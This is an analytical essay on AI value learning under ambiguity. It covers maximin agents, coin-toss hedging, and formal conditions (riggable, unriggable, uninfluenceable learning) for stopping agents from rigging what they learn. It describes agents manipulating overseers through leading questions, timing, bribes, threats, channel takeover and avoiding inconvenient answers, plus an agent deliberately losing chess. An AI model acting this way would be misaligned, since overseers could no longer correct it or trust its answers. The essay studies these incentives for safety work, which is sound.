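Kuzmics and colleagues give a reason why it could matter whether someone else tosses the coin. Someone who tosses a coin privately and gets heads then faces a bet on green at unknown odds, which they wanted to avoid. They may toss again, and could end up betting on white after all. The agent in the park has the same problem. If the coin selects the pool and the agent then recalculates, the pool's lowest value is −2 and the meadow's is 3, so the agent fills in the pond.

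Sticking to the toss means giving up a principle that many people find natural. In *Updating uncertainty-averse preferences*, Li (2022) describes two requirements for decisions over time. *Consequentialism* requires the decision-maker to ignore outcomes that can no longer happen. *Dynamic consistency* requires a plan that was best at the start to remain best as information arrives. Under standard assumptions about how people combine successive lotteries, no one who is averse to ambiguity can satisfy both. An agent that builds the pool because the coin might have selected the reserve violates consequentialism. Li cites an experiment in which people often kept consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency.

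An agent that can't commit to a choice in advance may also want to avoid information. The toss is worth 4 if someone else will carry out the result, but only 3 if the agent will see the coin and then change its mind, so the agent would give up as much as 1 in value to let someone else carry it out. In *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops found that people can also place a negative value on information that makes hedging impossible.

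### When the minimum comes after the toss

Even a binding toss loses to merging if the rule takes its minimum after the coin has landed, as the per-trajectory minimum does. Whichever plan the coin selects, one interpretation rates it at −2. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, covers both ways of scoring with a single number, $\delta$, for how far a person believes that tossing a coin removes the uncertainty. A lottery's value is $\delta$ times the minimum taken before the toss, plus $1-\delta$ times the average of the minimums taken after it. In the park, the coin toss scores

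$$4\delta-2(1-\delta)=6\delta-2,$$

so it beats the meadow only if $\delta$ is more than 5/6. (Saito's paper doesn't contain this application.) In Saito's model, people who are averse to uncertainty will pay a premium for known odds. If they can choose the colour they bet on, the premium shrinks as $\delta$ rises and disappears when $\delta$ is 1.

Economists disagree about when a coin toss should count as a hedge, and much depends on whether the unknown fact is settled before the toss. In his earlier *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2011), Saito argues that a toss made before the fact is settled protects a person only in advance, unlike one made afterwards. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, likewise show that a dynamically consistent person is indifferent to tosses made before the fact is settled but may strictly prefer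 some tosses made afterwards. This favours the coin in the park, because what the town meant was presumably settled before the agent tossed it. But the town may have only partly decided what it meant. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model a similar case, in which nature settles part of the uncertainty before a person moves and the rest afterwards, and randomising may remove only part of the ambiguity.

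Statisticians use the name Nature for the imaginary bookie who picks the worst case. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) studies a policymaker who has trial results from one population and must decide whether to introduce the policy in another. If Nature moves after seeing the data but before the policymaker tosses a coin, randomising can be the best choice, and is sometimes the only best choice, but there is no reason to randomise if Nature moves after the coin lands. Suppose the true effect in the trial is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the effect in the new population could differ from it by up to 2. Under the paper's formula for the case in which Nature sees the data, the policymaker introduces the policy with probability 3/4 after a positive result (a figure calculated for this report). So an agent that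 takes its minimum after hearing the overseer's answer may still have a reason to randomise, provided it takes the minimum before the coin toss.

They evaluate policies by regret, which doesn't justify the pond either. The largest regret is 7 for merging, 10 for doing nothing and 12 for the pool or the reserve. An agent limited to those plans therefore merges, but one that can also toss a coin does that instead, because the toss has a regret of 6 under both interpretations.

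Their framework also treats a 50% chance of introducing a policy as equivalent to introducing it for half the population. This suggests that an agent could hedge by splitting its choices instead of flipping a coin. If the town has two identical ponds whose values add up, making one a pool and the other a reserve is worth 8 under each interpretation, while filling in both ponds is worth 6. The agent knows the result in advance, so it has no reason to reconsider halfway through, and even the per-trajectory minimum favours keeping the ponds. An agent with many similar decisions may therefore have less reason to merge than an agent with one.

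Designers might not want to toss the coin for a single large decision. Suppose plan A were worth 1,008 under interpretation A and −1,000 under interpretation B, and plan B the reverse. The toss would still score 4 in advance, compared with 3 for the meadow, but it would lose 1,000 half the time. Designers who chose maximin to rule out disasters would probably prefer the meadow. Taking the minimum after the toss would prevent such gambles, but it would also restore the incentive to fill in the pond.

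### Maximin and the least favourable prior

The coin toss is worth 4, which is also the lowest value that an expected-value agent can face across all possible values of $p$. These numbers match because of a general theorem. With finitely many interpretations and plans,

$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_i V_i(\sigma)\;=\;\min_{p}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_i p_i V_i(\pi),$$

where $\sigma$ can be any plan or lottery over plans and $p$ assigns a probability to each interpretation. The left side is what a maximin agent can guarantee if it may randomise. The right side is what an expected-value agent gets if it has the *least favourable prior*, the assignment of probabilities that makes its best option as poor as possible. In the park, the least favourable prior is even odds.

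Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, state the theorem in terms of losses and note that it fails without randomisation. In the park example, the left side is 3 without a coin, while the right side is still 4. With infinitely many possibilities, the theorem can fail even when the agent randomises. In their example, a statistician and Nature each name a fraction of the form 1/n, and whoever names the smaller one wins. Whichever side has to commit first can be beaten almost every time. An agent with a short list of interpretations doesn't face this problem. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that the standard theorems cover agents with randomised policies in discrete problems, but leaves open whether they extend to richer sets of beliefs.

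The same paper warns that a policy that is optimal for the worst-case belief need not be a maximin policy. At even odds, always building the pool has the same expected value as tossing the coin, but its lowest value is −2. The converse is more reliable, and *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* gives conditions under which some maximin choice is optimal for a worst-case distribution. In the park, the maximin agent acts like an expected-value agent that assigns even odds and breaks the tie with a fair coin. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes more generally that a person who follows this approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility.

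This weakens the claim that maximin gives an agent a special incentive to remove ambiguity. Suppose the meadow is worth $m$ under both interpretations. An expected-value agent that gives the interpretations even odds also fills in the pond if $m$ is more than 4, while a maximin agent that can commit to the result of a coin toss leaves the pond in place if $m$ is less than 4. The incentive is specific to maximin only when $m$ is between 0 and 4 and the agent either can't randomise, can't commit to the result, or takes its minimum after the toss.

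Part of the claim still holds, because the least favourable prior depends on which plans are available. If a by-law forbids the reserve, the coin no longer helps, since any lottery that includes the pool is worth less than 3 under B. A maximin agent then fills in the pond, acting as if A had a probability of at most 5/12. An expected-value agent that still believes the odds are even builds the pool. The by-law gave no information about what the town meant, but it changed the belief that the maximin agent appears to act on. A randomising maximin agent can therefore merge where an agent with stable beliefs would not, especially when the plan that would have balanced the gamble is unavailable.

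### Going where interpretations agree and removing what they dispute

The payoff table doesn't show whether merging destroys anything. The values would also be 3 and 3 if the agent left the pond alone and sowed a meadow on an empty field next to it. The town would have little reason to object to that. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing the best value achievable under each interpretation before and after the agent acts. If the agent sows the meadow next door, the pool and the reserve both remain possible. If it fills in the pond, the best achievable value under each interpretation falls from 10 to 3.

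By this measure, walking to the far cell of the corridor was harmless, because the disputed middle cell was still one step away. The robot built by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also left the disputed cells untouched when it drove to the target that both sensors recognised. By contrast, filling in the pond lowers the achievable value under each interpretation by 7. Merging the interpretations this way therefore makes sense only if asking which one is right would lose the agent more than 7.

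The loss matters even if no answer is available today. Suppose there is a probability $r$ that the overseer will answer next month, free of charge and truthfully. An agent that waits, and fills in the pond only if no answer comes, can expect

$$10r+3(1-r)=3+7r$$

under either interpretation. Filling in the pond now is worth 3. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay costs more than $7r$, which is 0.7 for a one-in-ten chance of an answer. If the agent could dig the pond out again cheaply, it would have less reason to wait. A maximin agent that evaluates whole plans would take all this into account without any special concern for irreversible actions. One that looks only at the immediate results of its next action would miss it.

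### An interpretation missing from the list

Merging scores higher than the default under every listed interpretation, but that only guarantees it isn't a bad plan if the right interpretation is on the list. Suppose the right one is a third interpretation, C, under which improving the park includes protecting the houses around it. The pond collects storm water that would otherwise run into their cellars. The pool and the reserve would both keep the basin, so they score 0 under C, the same as the default. Losing the pond scores −5.

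With C on the list, the agreement rule forbids merging but still allows the coin toss, which is worth 4, 4 and 0. Oddly, the rule also forbids the agent to ask a question if asking loses any value, because doing nothing already satisfies C and the answer would add nothing under C. If the designers never thought of C, the rule allows merging, because merging passes under every interpretation on the list.

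How much this matters depends partly on how likely C is. If C has probability $\varepsilon$, the expected value of merging is

$$3(1-\varepsilon)-5\varepsilon=3-8\varepsilon,$$

which stays above the default until $\varepsilon$ reaches 3/8. The defender can fairly say that a remote possibility of flooded cellars doesn't make the meadow worse than a stagnant pond. But the result is sensitive to the size of the loss. At −500, a probability of about 0.6% would be enough. Designers who adopt a worst-case rule usually do so because they don't trust estimates of this kind, and the rule can't protect them from a case they left out.

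There is also some reason to expect missing interpretations to concern the same things that an agent removes. An agent looking for a way to stop A and B from disagreeing will look at what they disagree about. If people care enough about a pond to want incompatible things done with it, the pond may well matter in other ways too. This is a conjecture about how human wishes cluster, and the decision-theoretic results above neither support nor undermine it.

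Experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show how an interpretation can be left out. They caution that their method can't be expected to work unless its prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In later experiments, meant to be more realistic, they gave the robot no label for lava. The robot avoided lava nearly as well as it had with a label when it reasoned directly from raw sensor readings. Avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier first sorted every patch of ground into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A designer who lists interpretations only in terms of swimmers and wildlife similarly leaves out storm water.

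Irreversibility makes such an omission harder to correct. While the pond is there, A and B disagree, so an agent that follows the deference rule asks the overseer, who might reply that neither interpretation is adequate because the pond keeps the cellars dry. After the agent has sown the meadow, A and B no longer disagree, so the agent doesn't ask, and the town may not find out that the pond kept the cellars dry until the next heavy storm.

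## Calculating the gain from shaping the overseer's answers

An agent that asks questions can usually choose whom to ask, when to ask and how to phrase the question, and each choice can affect the answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways a capable agent could exploit this. It could pick a particular person, or wait until that person is tired. It could use vague wording, leading questions, or a hypothetical case chosen for the reaction it provokes. For example, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. If the agent generalises from simple cases, it can present whichever one generalises in the direction it prefers. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel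 and send itself the answer.

The Alignment Newsletter gives an example of a leading question. Sandra, a student, expects her teacher to say a project is due this week. She asks whether it is due next week or the week after, and the teacher replies "next week".

An agent can also delay when an answer becomes binding. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that meets two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. The agent must accept the truthful guard's answer once it is sure which guard that is. If it expects an inconvenient answer, it can stop investigating just short of certainty, or use the delay to take control of the truthful guard. *Proper value learning through indifference* describes how an agent could reach the conclusion it prefers without involving the overseer, by choosing the order in which it processes its evidence. Programmers would find this hard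 to detect, because the agent may understand its own updating better than they do.

Asking people at random wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, an agent wants to know whether cake or death is better. There are 100 people who would say "cake" and one who would say "death". The agent is also in charge of creating the next 1,000 people, and asks its question only after they exist. If it had to ask a random member of the original population, it would hear "death" about 1% of the time. By making all 1,000 newcomers prefer death, it could raise that to about 91%. (The random choice and the percentages are additions made here.)

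Some experimental evidence suggests that people's answers can change while their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught participants the scoring rules of a delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. A route could look good because it collected many points or because it involved few bad decisions. Some participants saw one of these measures beside each route, without being told to use it, and their choices moved towards that measure. Training people to use one of the measures also moved their choices towards it. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects, which were significant for some measures in some settings.

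The groups were small, with about 40 people in each display condition and ten in each training condition. The participants also had no personal stake in the routes, so we can't tell from the results how easily an agent could change answers about things people care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to make human feedback easier for algorithms to interpret, but an agent could use the same methods to get a convenient answer.

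### Cake or Death

Armstrong calculates the incentive using a thought experiment named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that its goal is to bake cakes or to cause deaths. It has the means to bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each is worth 1 if it is the right goal. The agent can first ask its programmer which goal is right, at no cost, and will adopt the answer. It chooses the action $a$ that maximises

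$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid a)\sum_{i}P(u_i\text{ is right}\mid w)\,u_i(w),$$

where each $w$ is a world, including any answer the agent hears and what it does afterwards.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 1.5 because it thinks there is a 50% chance that death is the right goal. If it asks without knowing the answer in advance, it is equally likely to bake a cake worth 1 or cause three deaths worth 3. Asking is therefore worth 2 in *Cake, or death!*, an earlier post on the problem, so the agent asks.

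A small change to the formula can remove this motive. Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values. It currently values a cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking is worth their average, 1. It doesn't ask, because it expects its future self to pursue a goal that it only half accepts today. Armstrong calls this the *naive* Cake or Death problem. Carroll and colleagues find a similar effect when a system learns a person's preferences once and then keeps using them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories and he never returns to his former views.

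In the *sophisticated* version, the agent does judge future actions by its future values, but it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asked, it would bake one cake, so asking is worth 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's odds stay even until someone gives it an answer. It therefore avoids the question and causes three deaths.

| What the agent expects to hear | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
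|---|---|---|
| "Cake" or "death", equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| "Cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Death" | 3 | 1.5 |

The last row is this report's addition. More generally, if the agent expects to hear "cake" with probability $q$, asking is worth $3-2q$, so it refuses to ask once it is more than 75% sure of that answer. Armstrong points out that the incentive reverses if cake is the easy option. An agent that could bake three cakes or cause one death, and expected to hear "cake", would be keen to ask and would sacrifice some utility for the chance. By the same arithmetic, it would sacrifice up to 1.5.

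*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) recounts I. J. Good's proof that free information can't make an expected-utility maximiser foreseeably worse off. In an example that Neth takes from Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is considering booking a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Asking her first raises the average value from 10 to 18, because Alice will turn down the hotel if she doesn't like it. Good's theorem assumes that learning changes only the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't rule out every refusal to hear a free answer. In the sophisticated Cake or Death problem, hearing the answer changes the agent's goal, even though the agent already knew what the answer would be.

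London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem that pausing to clarify one's values before acting has positive expected value under certain conditions. One condition is that the agent's current valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have after further thought. The agent that foresees "cake" breaks this condition because it values three deaths at 1.5 now but knows that it would value them at 0 after asking.

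One solution is for the agent to treat its prediction of the answer as evidence about the goal. A reader of *Cake, or death!* suggests that the problem goes away if each possible world specifies what the programmer would say if asked, even when nobody asks. The agent would then be sure that cake is right as soon as it could predict the answer, so it would gain nothing from silence. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah also blames the way the agent updates. Suppose a robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats, and finds apples easier to pick up than bananas. It can throw away the bananas, watch her eat an apple, and conclude that she likes apples. Alice preferred apples all along, so a faulty update rule can create an incentive even when the goal isn't ambiguous.

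Armstrong also describes a case in which the agent has a motive to avoid advice, though cake and death each remain 50% likely to be right throughout. The agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It will find out before acting, so without further advice it expects to make three of the easy thing, worth 1.5 because that thing is 50% likely to be the right goal. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right goal is the hard one, it prefers not to listen, because if it listened it would make only one thing, worth 1. Since the odds stay the same, this motive doesn't show up as an expected shift toward either goal.

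### A child with two parents to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a small simulated world built around a similar choice. The agent represents a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The world is a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, in the second square from the left. Its father is one square to the west and its mother is two squares to the east. Some money is directly north of the agent, and a stethoscope is directly south.

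The "banker" interpretation gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, while the "doctor" interpretation gives a reward of 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for each turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall. If the agent hasn't asked anyone, it gives each interpretation a probability of 1/2.

Armstrong and colleagues compare this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which pursues whatever career the mother would name if asked, whether or not it asks her. They calculate the true reward from the mother's answer, which they treat as correct. Both agents learn by Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each agent under four sets of beliefs about what the parents would say.

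| What the agent believes the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
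| Same answer from both, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks a **pointless question**. It knows that its mother will say "banker", but it can't count the full reward for the money until she says so. Visiting her and returning for the money takes five turns, while the counterfactual agent reaches the money in one. Going straight to the money would score 0.4 higher under both interpretations, but the standard agent makes the detour because asking raises the reward it counts from 4.9 to 9.5. It would therefore accept a further penalty of up to 4.6 for asking (a figure calculated here).

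The agent reaches the right object only because the mother happens to be the authority. If the father's answer were correct, the agent would receive a true reward of −0.5 for the same trip.

In the second case, the agent **refuses to ask**. Either parent would say "doctor", after which it could earn at most 0.7. If it asks nobody, it expects 4.9 from the money (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). It therefore goes straight to the money and gets a true reward of −0.1, although the stethoscope was just as close.

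In the third case, the agent asks the father, the nearer parent, because his answer is as likely as the mother's to be "banker" and asking him takes two fewer turns. When the parents agree, the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3, for an overall average of 2.45. It would have done better to go straight to the money without asking either parent, which has a true average of 4.9 (also calculated here). Asking the mother, who gives the correct answer, is worth 5.0, only 0.1 more than taking the money without asking.

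This agent chooses the father only because he is closer, but a little extra information could change that. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* discusses a similar instability in learning processes that an agent can influence but can't push in a particular direction on average. Suppose the agent overhears that its father would say "doctor". Asking him is now worth 0.7 and asking nobody is worth 4.9, but asking the mother is worth 5.0. The agent therefore makes the longer trip in the hope of a better answer. (These figures are also additions made here.)

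The fourth case causes no trouble because the parents always agree, so it doesn't matter which one the agent asks. Armstrong and colleagues call the learning process uninfluenceable in this case and riggable in the first two, where the agent's actions can shift the expected result.

### A maximin agent in the same world

The agents in the gridworld maximise expected reward. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, keep the same rewards and distances but use a maximin agent. This agent scores an episode by its lowest reward under any interpretation still possible at the end. If it can assign probabilities to the answers it might hear, it takes the expected score over them.

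If the agent asks nobody, both interpretations remain. The money is worth 9.9 to a banker but −0.1 to a doctor, and the stethoscope is worth 0.9 to a doctor but −0.1 to a banker. A deterministic agent scores −0.1 whichever object it chooses. If the agent asks the father, his answer removes one interpretation, and the agent scores 9.7 if he says "banker" or 0.7 if he says "doctor".

When the maximin agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", it asks, because asking raises its score from −0.1 to 0.7. The expected-value agent doesn't ask, because asking would lower its score from 4.9 to 0.7. The maximin agent's true reward is also 0.7, compared with −0.1 for the expected-value agent, so caution improves its behaviour here. But when the maximin agent knows that its mother would say "banker", it has a stronger reason than the expected-value agent to ask the pointless question. Asking raises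 its score by 9.6, to 9.5, while the expected-value agent gains only 4.6. The maximin agent would therefore accept more than twice the penalty to hear an answer it already knows.

The contrast is larger when the agent doesn't know what either parent would say. Asking the father then raises the expected-value agent's score by 0.3, from 4.9 to 5.2, and the maximin agent's score by 5.3, from −0.1 to 5.2.

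Most of that gain comes from replacing a pessimistic score with an average, rather than from knowing which career to pursue. The two agents score the same after asking, but differ by 5.0 before it. Before it gets an answer, the maximin agent judges each plan by the interpretation that rates it worst. When it considers asking, it averages over the possible answers, and expects to hear "banker" half the time. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) notes that in models of this kind, the size of the set of possibilities reflects both how little the decision-maker knows and how cautious it is. An answer that shrinks the set therefore also makes the agent less cautious.

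*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020) studies a parallel case in which a sender tries to influence an ambiguity-averse receiver. Earlier research had found that the sender could benefit from making its messages ambiguous. Cheng shows that all of this extra benefit comes from the receiver's dynamic inconsistency, so ambiguous messages have no advantage over ordinary persuasion when the receiver is dynamically consistent. The maximin agent in the gridworld has a similar inconsistency, but because it asks the questions itself, it can exploit that inconsistency to improve its own score.

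### Allowing the agent to toss a coin

The score of −0.1 assumes that the agent can't randomise. Suppose it can, and that it takes its minimum after hearing any answer but before tossing a coin. If it asks nobody, it should go to the money with probability 1/11 and to the stethoscope with probability 10/11. Its expected reward is then

$$\tfrac{10}{11}-0.1\approx 0.81$$

under both interpretations.

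| Agent | Score without asking | Father says "doctor" | Father says "banker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 4.9 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Maximin, deterministic | −0.1 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Maximin, randomising | 0.81 | 0.7 | 9.7 |

The randomising agent no longer has an incentive to hear "doctor", because 0.7 is less than 0.81. If it knows that both parents would say "doctor", it tosses the coin instead of asking. This does little harm, since its true reward averages 0.81, compared with 0.7 if it had asked its father and 0.9 for the counterfactual agent.

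The other conclusions still hold. The randomising agent still gains 8.69 by visiting a mother it knows will say "banker". If it doesn't know what either parent will say, asking the father raises its score by 4.39, far more than the expected-value agent's 0.3. If the probability of "banker" is $r$, asking the father is worth $0.7+9r$. The expected-value agent asks him if $r$ is above about 47%, the randomising maximin agent asks if it is above about 1.2%, and the deterministic maximin agent always asks.

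As in the park example, the coin helps only an agent that sticks to the result. An agent that recalculates after the toss behaves like the deterministic agent and visits its father even if it expects him to say "doctor".

In every row of the table, hearing "banker" is worth 9 more than hearing "doctor", so the agent would gain the same amount by changing the answer from "doctor" to "banker" however cautious it is. Caution does affect whether the agent wants an answer at all, and therefore how often it has a reason to approach the overseer.

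The difference between the expected-value agent and the randomising one also depends on the unequal rewards. If the stethoscope were worth 10 as well, both agents would score 4.9 without asking and 9.7 after asking the father, a gain of 4.8. With the original rewards, the randomising agent scores the same as an expected-value agent that thought "banker" had only a 1/11 chance of being right. But it expects its father to say "banker" half the time, and this mismatch makes asking look much more valuable. A deterministic maximin agent would gain 9.8 from asking even with equal rewards.

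### When any definite answer will do

To find the conditions under which caution makes an agent eager to ask, let $v_i$ be the best value achievable under interpretation $i$, and let $c$ be what the agent loses by asking. If it can foresee that the answer will be $i$, asking is worth $v_i-c$. Let $e$ be the expected-value agent's score without asking, and let $w$ be the maximin agent's. The expected-value agent avoids the question while the maximin agent seeks it out if

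$$w\;<\;v_i-c\;<\;e.$$

The sophisticated Cake or Death problem meets this condition. Without asking, a deterministic maximin agent scores 0, because whatever it does is worth nothing under one of the interpretations. If it can randomise, it bakes the cake with probability 3/4 and scores 0.75. Hearing "cake" is worth 1, which is more than either score but less than the 1.5 that led the expected-value agent not to ask. The maximin agent therefore asks, whether or not it can randomise.

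Ruling out an interpretation never lowers the score of a maximin agent that counts only the remaining ones, so such an agent would avoid a definite answer, however inconvenient, only because of the penalty for getting it. In the gridworld, the deterministic agent will accept any answer that carries a penalty below 1, the penalty for ten extra turns. The randomising agent's limit is about 0.09, less than the penalty for one extra turn, so it avoids a father who will say "doctor".

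The eagerness would be welcome if it led the agent to seek good advice. But its score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, just as it didn't when the agent talked the overseer out of B. The agent would have no reason to wait until its father was well rested, or to tell him something that might make him reconsider. If it could influence him, it would try to make him say "banker".

A maximin agent can avoid this problem by taking its minimum at the start, over a fixed set, as *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) does when it defines the value of an experiment. Suppose the parents always agree and are right. The agent must then consider two worlds, one in which "banker" is correct and one in which "doctor" is. If it always asks its father, its lowest expected reward is 0.7, less than the 0.81 from tossing a coin. It does best by asking him one time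 in ten and otherwise going straight to the stethoscope, which gives an expected reward of 0.88 in both worlds. Access to a truthful father is therefore worth only 0.07 to this agent, rather than 4.39.

In the gridworld, an agent that takes its minimum at the start also cares about how reliable its father is. It benefits from following his advice only if he is right more than 61% of the time. Neth explains that agents that give special weight to bad outcomes sometimes avoid information because it might be misleading. An agent that scores itself by the remaining interpretations would ask its father even if he were always wrong.

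## Telling manipulation of the answers from ordinary learning

A small addition to what an agent can do may turn learning into manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters a secret password, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password while supposedly asking for it. The reply to a fixed request would show whether the user knew the password, but if the algorithm can send any message, the user may only be repeating what it just told them.

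An observer can't always tell from an agent's behaviour whether it is manipulating the answers. An agent that maximises expected value under a learning process acts exactly like an agent with one fixed reward function, which gives each history the average reward that the process assigns to it. Knowing that function isn't enough to tell whether the agent can manipulate the process. The tests researchers have proposed therefore examine how the process turns the agent's observations and actions into an interpretation of its goal.

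### Averages that no action can shift

An agent that follows Bayes' rule can't plan to move its factual beliefs in a chosen direction. Suppose it gives a hypothesis $h$ the probability $P(h)$ and is about to find out whether $o$ is true. The average of what it will believe afterwards is

$$P(h\mid o)P(o)+P(h\mid \neg o)P(\neg o)=P(h),$$

which is what it believes already. Armstrong asks for the same property in beliefs about goals. Write $C(u)$ for the claim that $u$ is the right interpretation, and call the probability the agent gives to that claim its *credence* in $u$. *Conservation of expected ethics* requires that

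$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))\quad\text{for every interpretation }u\text{ and every action }a.$$

The condition still allows a question to move the agent's credence in cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, as long as the two results are equally likely. The sophisticated Cake or Death problem violates it because the agent knows that asking will move its credence in cake to 1, while not asking will leave it at 0.5.

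Conservation of expected ethics doesn't remove every motive to avoid an answer. When a reliable source was about to say that the right goal was the hard one, the agent preferred not to listen, although its odds stayed even. We can see why by separating the situations in which cake is easy from those in which it is hard.

| Credence in cake | If cake is easy | If cake is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
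| After listening | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After not listening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Listening leaves the average alone but changes both of the figures behind it. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big]=P(C(u)\mid h).$$

An agent that meets this condition already believes that the hard goal is the right one, whether or not it listens. It expects to make one unit of the hard thing either way, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. It also learns about its goal only to make better decisions.

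Armstrong isn't sure how to build such an agent, or whether the condition is too strong to be useful. He suggests it may have to cover fewer facts. He also thinks designers might want a young agent to actively seek out its values. That would upset the balance, because an agent rewarded for having learned something might avoid a person likely to contradict it.

### Riggable processes

*Unriggability* applies the same idea to complete policies, starting from any point in an episode. A learning process $\rho$ takes a complete history $h_n$, containing everything the agent did and observed, and gives a probability to each reward function. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be their average, weighted by those probabilities. Let $\xi$ stand for the agent's beliefs about its environment. The process is unriggable if, after every partial history $h_m$, the expected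 result

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable.

For the child with two parents, the process is unriggable when the mother and the father are equally likely to say "banker". It is riggable if the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", because the child can then choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

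A riggable learning process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. The child in the gridworld did this when it asked its mother a question, although going straight to the money would have scored higher under both interpretations. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that an agent maximising expected value never does it if its learning process is unriggable.

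They also prove that every riggable process is one relabelling away from this behaviour. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the process alone. Applying the construction in their proof to the two parents gives these rewards (a calculation made here):

| Relabelled interpretation | Ask the mother, who says "banker" | Ask the father, who says "doctor" |
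|---|---|---|
| Banker | 1 | 2 |
| Doctor | −1 | 0 |

The child compares a banker's 1 with a doctor's 0 and asks the mother, although asking the father scores higher in each row. A riggable process may do no damage with its current rewards, but the theorem implies that this safety depends on those particular rewards, so a designer can't count on it when reusing the process with new ones.

### Learning about a fact

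Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show that an agent can also manipulate an unriggable process. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets a reward if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

The agent has a 1/2 chance of ending up with "white wins" as its goal whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. Although this average stays the same, pressing the switch completely reverses what the agent was supposed to learn and rewards it for its own defeat. Losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch and loses deliberately.

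*Uninfluenceability* rules this out by requiring the goal to depend on a fact that the agent can discover but not change. Let $\mu$ be the environment, including what people in it would say. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment, and the agent's credences come from that rule together with its beliefs about which environment it is in:

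$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

In a causal diagram of an influenceable process, arrows run from the agent's policy to the history and from the history to the reward function. If the process is uninfluenceable, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment. The history is evidence about the environment, but no arrow runs from it to the reward function. If we average the resulting beliefs about the reward function over everything the agent might see next, the policy drops out, which is why every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

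The chess process fails the test. If the coin will land heads, the goal would have to be "white wins" when the agent leaves the switch alone and "white doesn't win" when the agent presses it, so the coin alone can't determine the goal. Learning from two parents who may disagree fails for the same reason. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the mother's answer makes banking right for certain and the father's makes medicine right for certain, and no rule $\eta$ can give both results.

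Pressing the switch also violates the version of conservation that is conditional on every fact, because the agent's credence in "white wins", given that the coin lands heads, depends on whether the agent pressed the switch. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes uninfluenceability in much the same way, as being unriggable given all the background information about the universe.

### What the theorem linking the two tests leaves open

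Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history, in a world where every observation is as likely as before. An agent that maximises expected value behaves identically under both.

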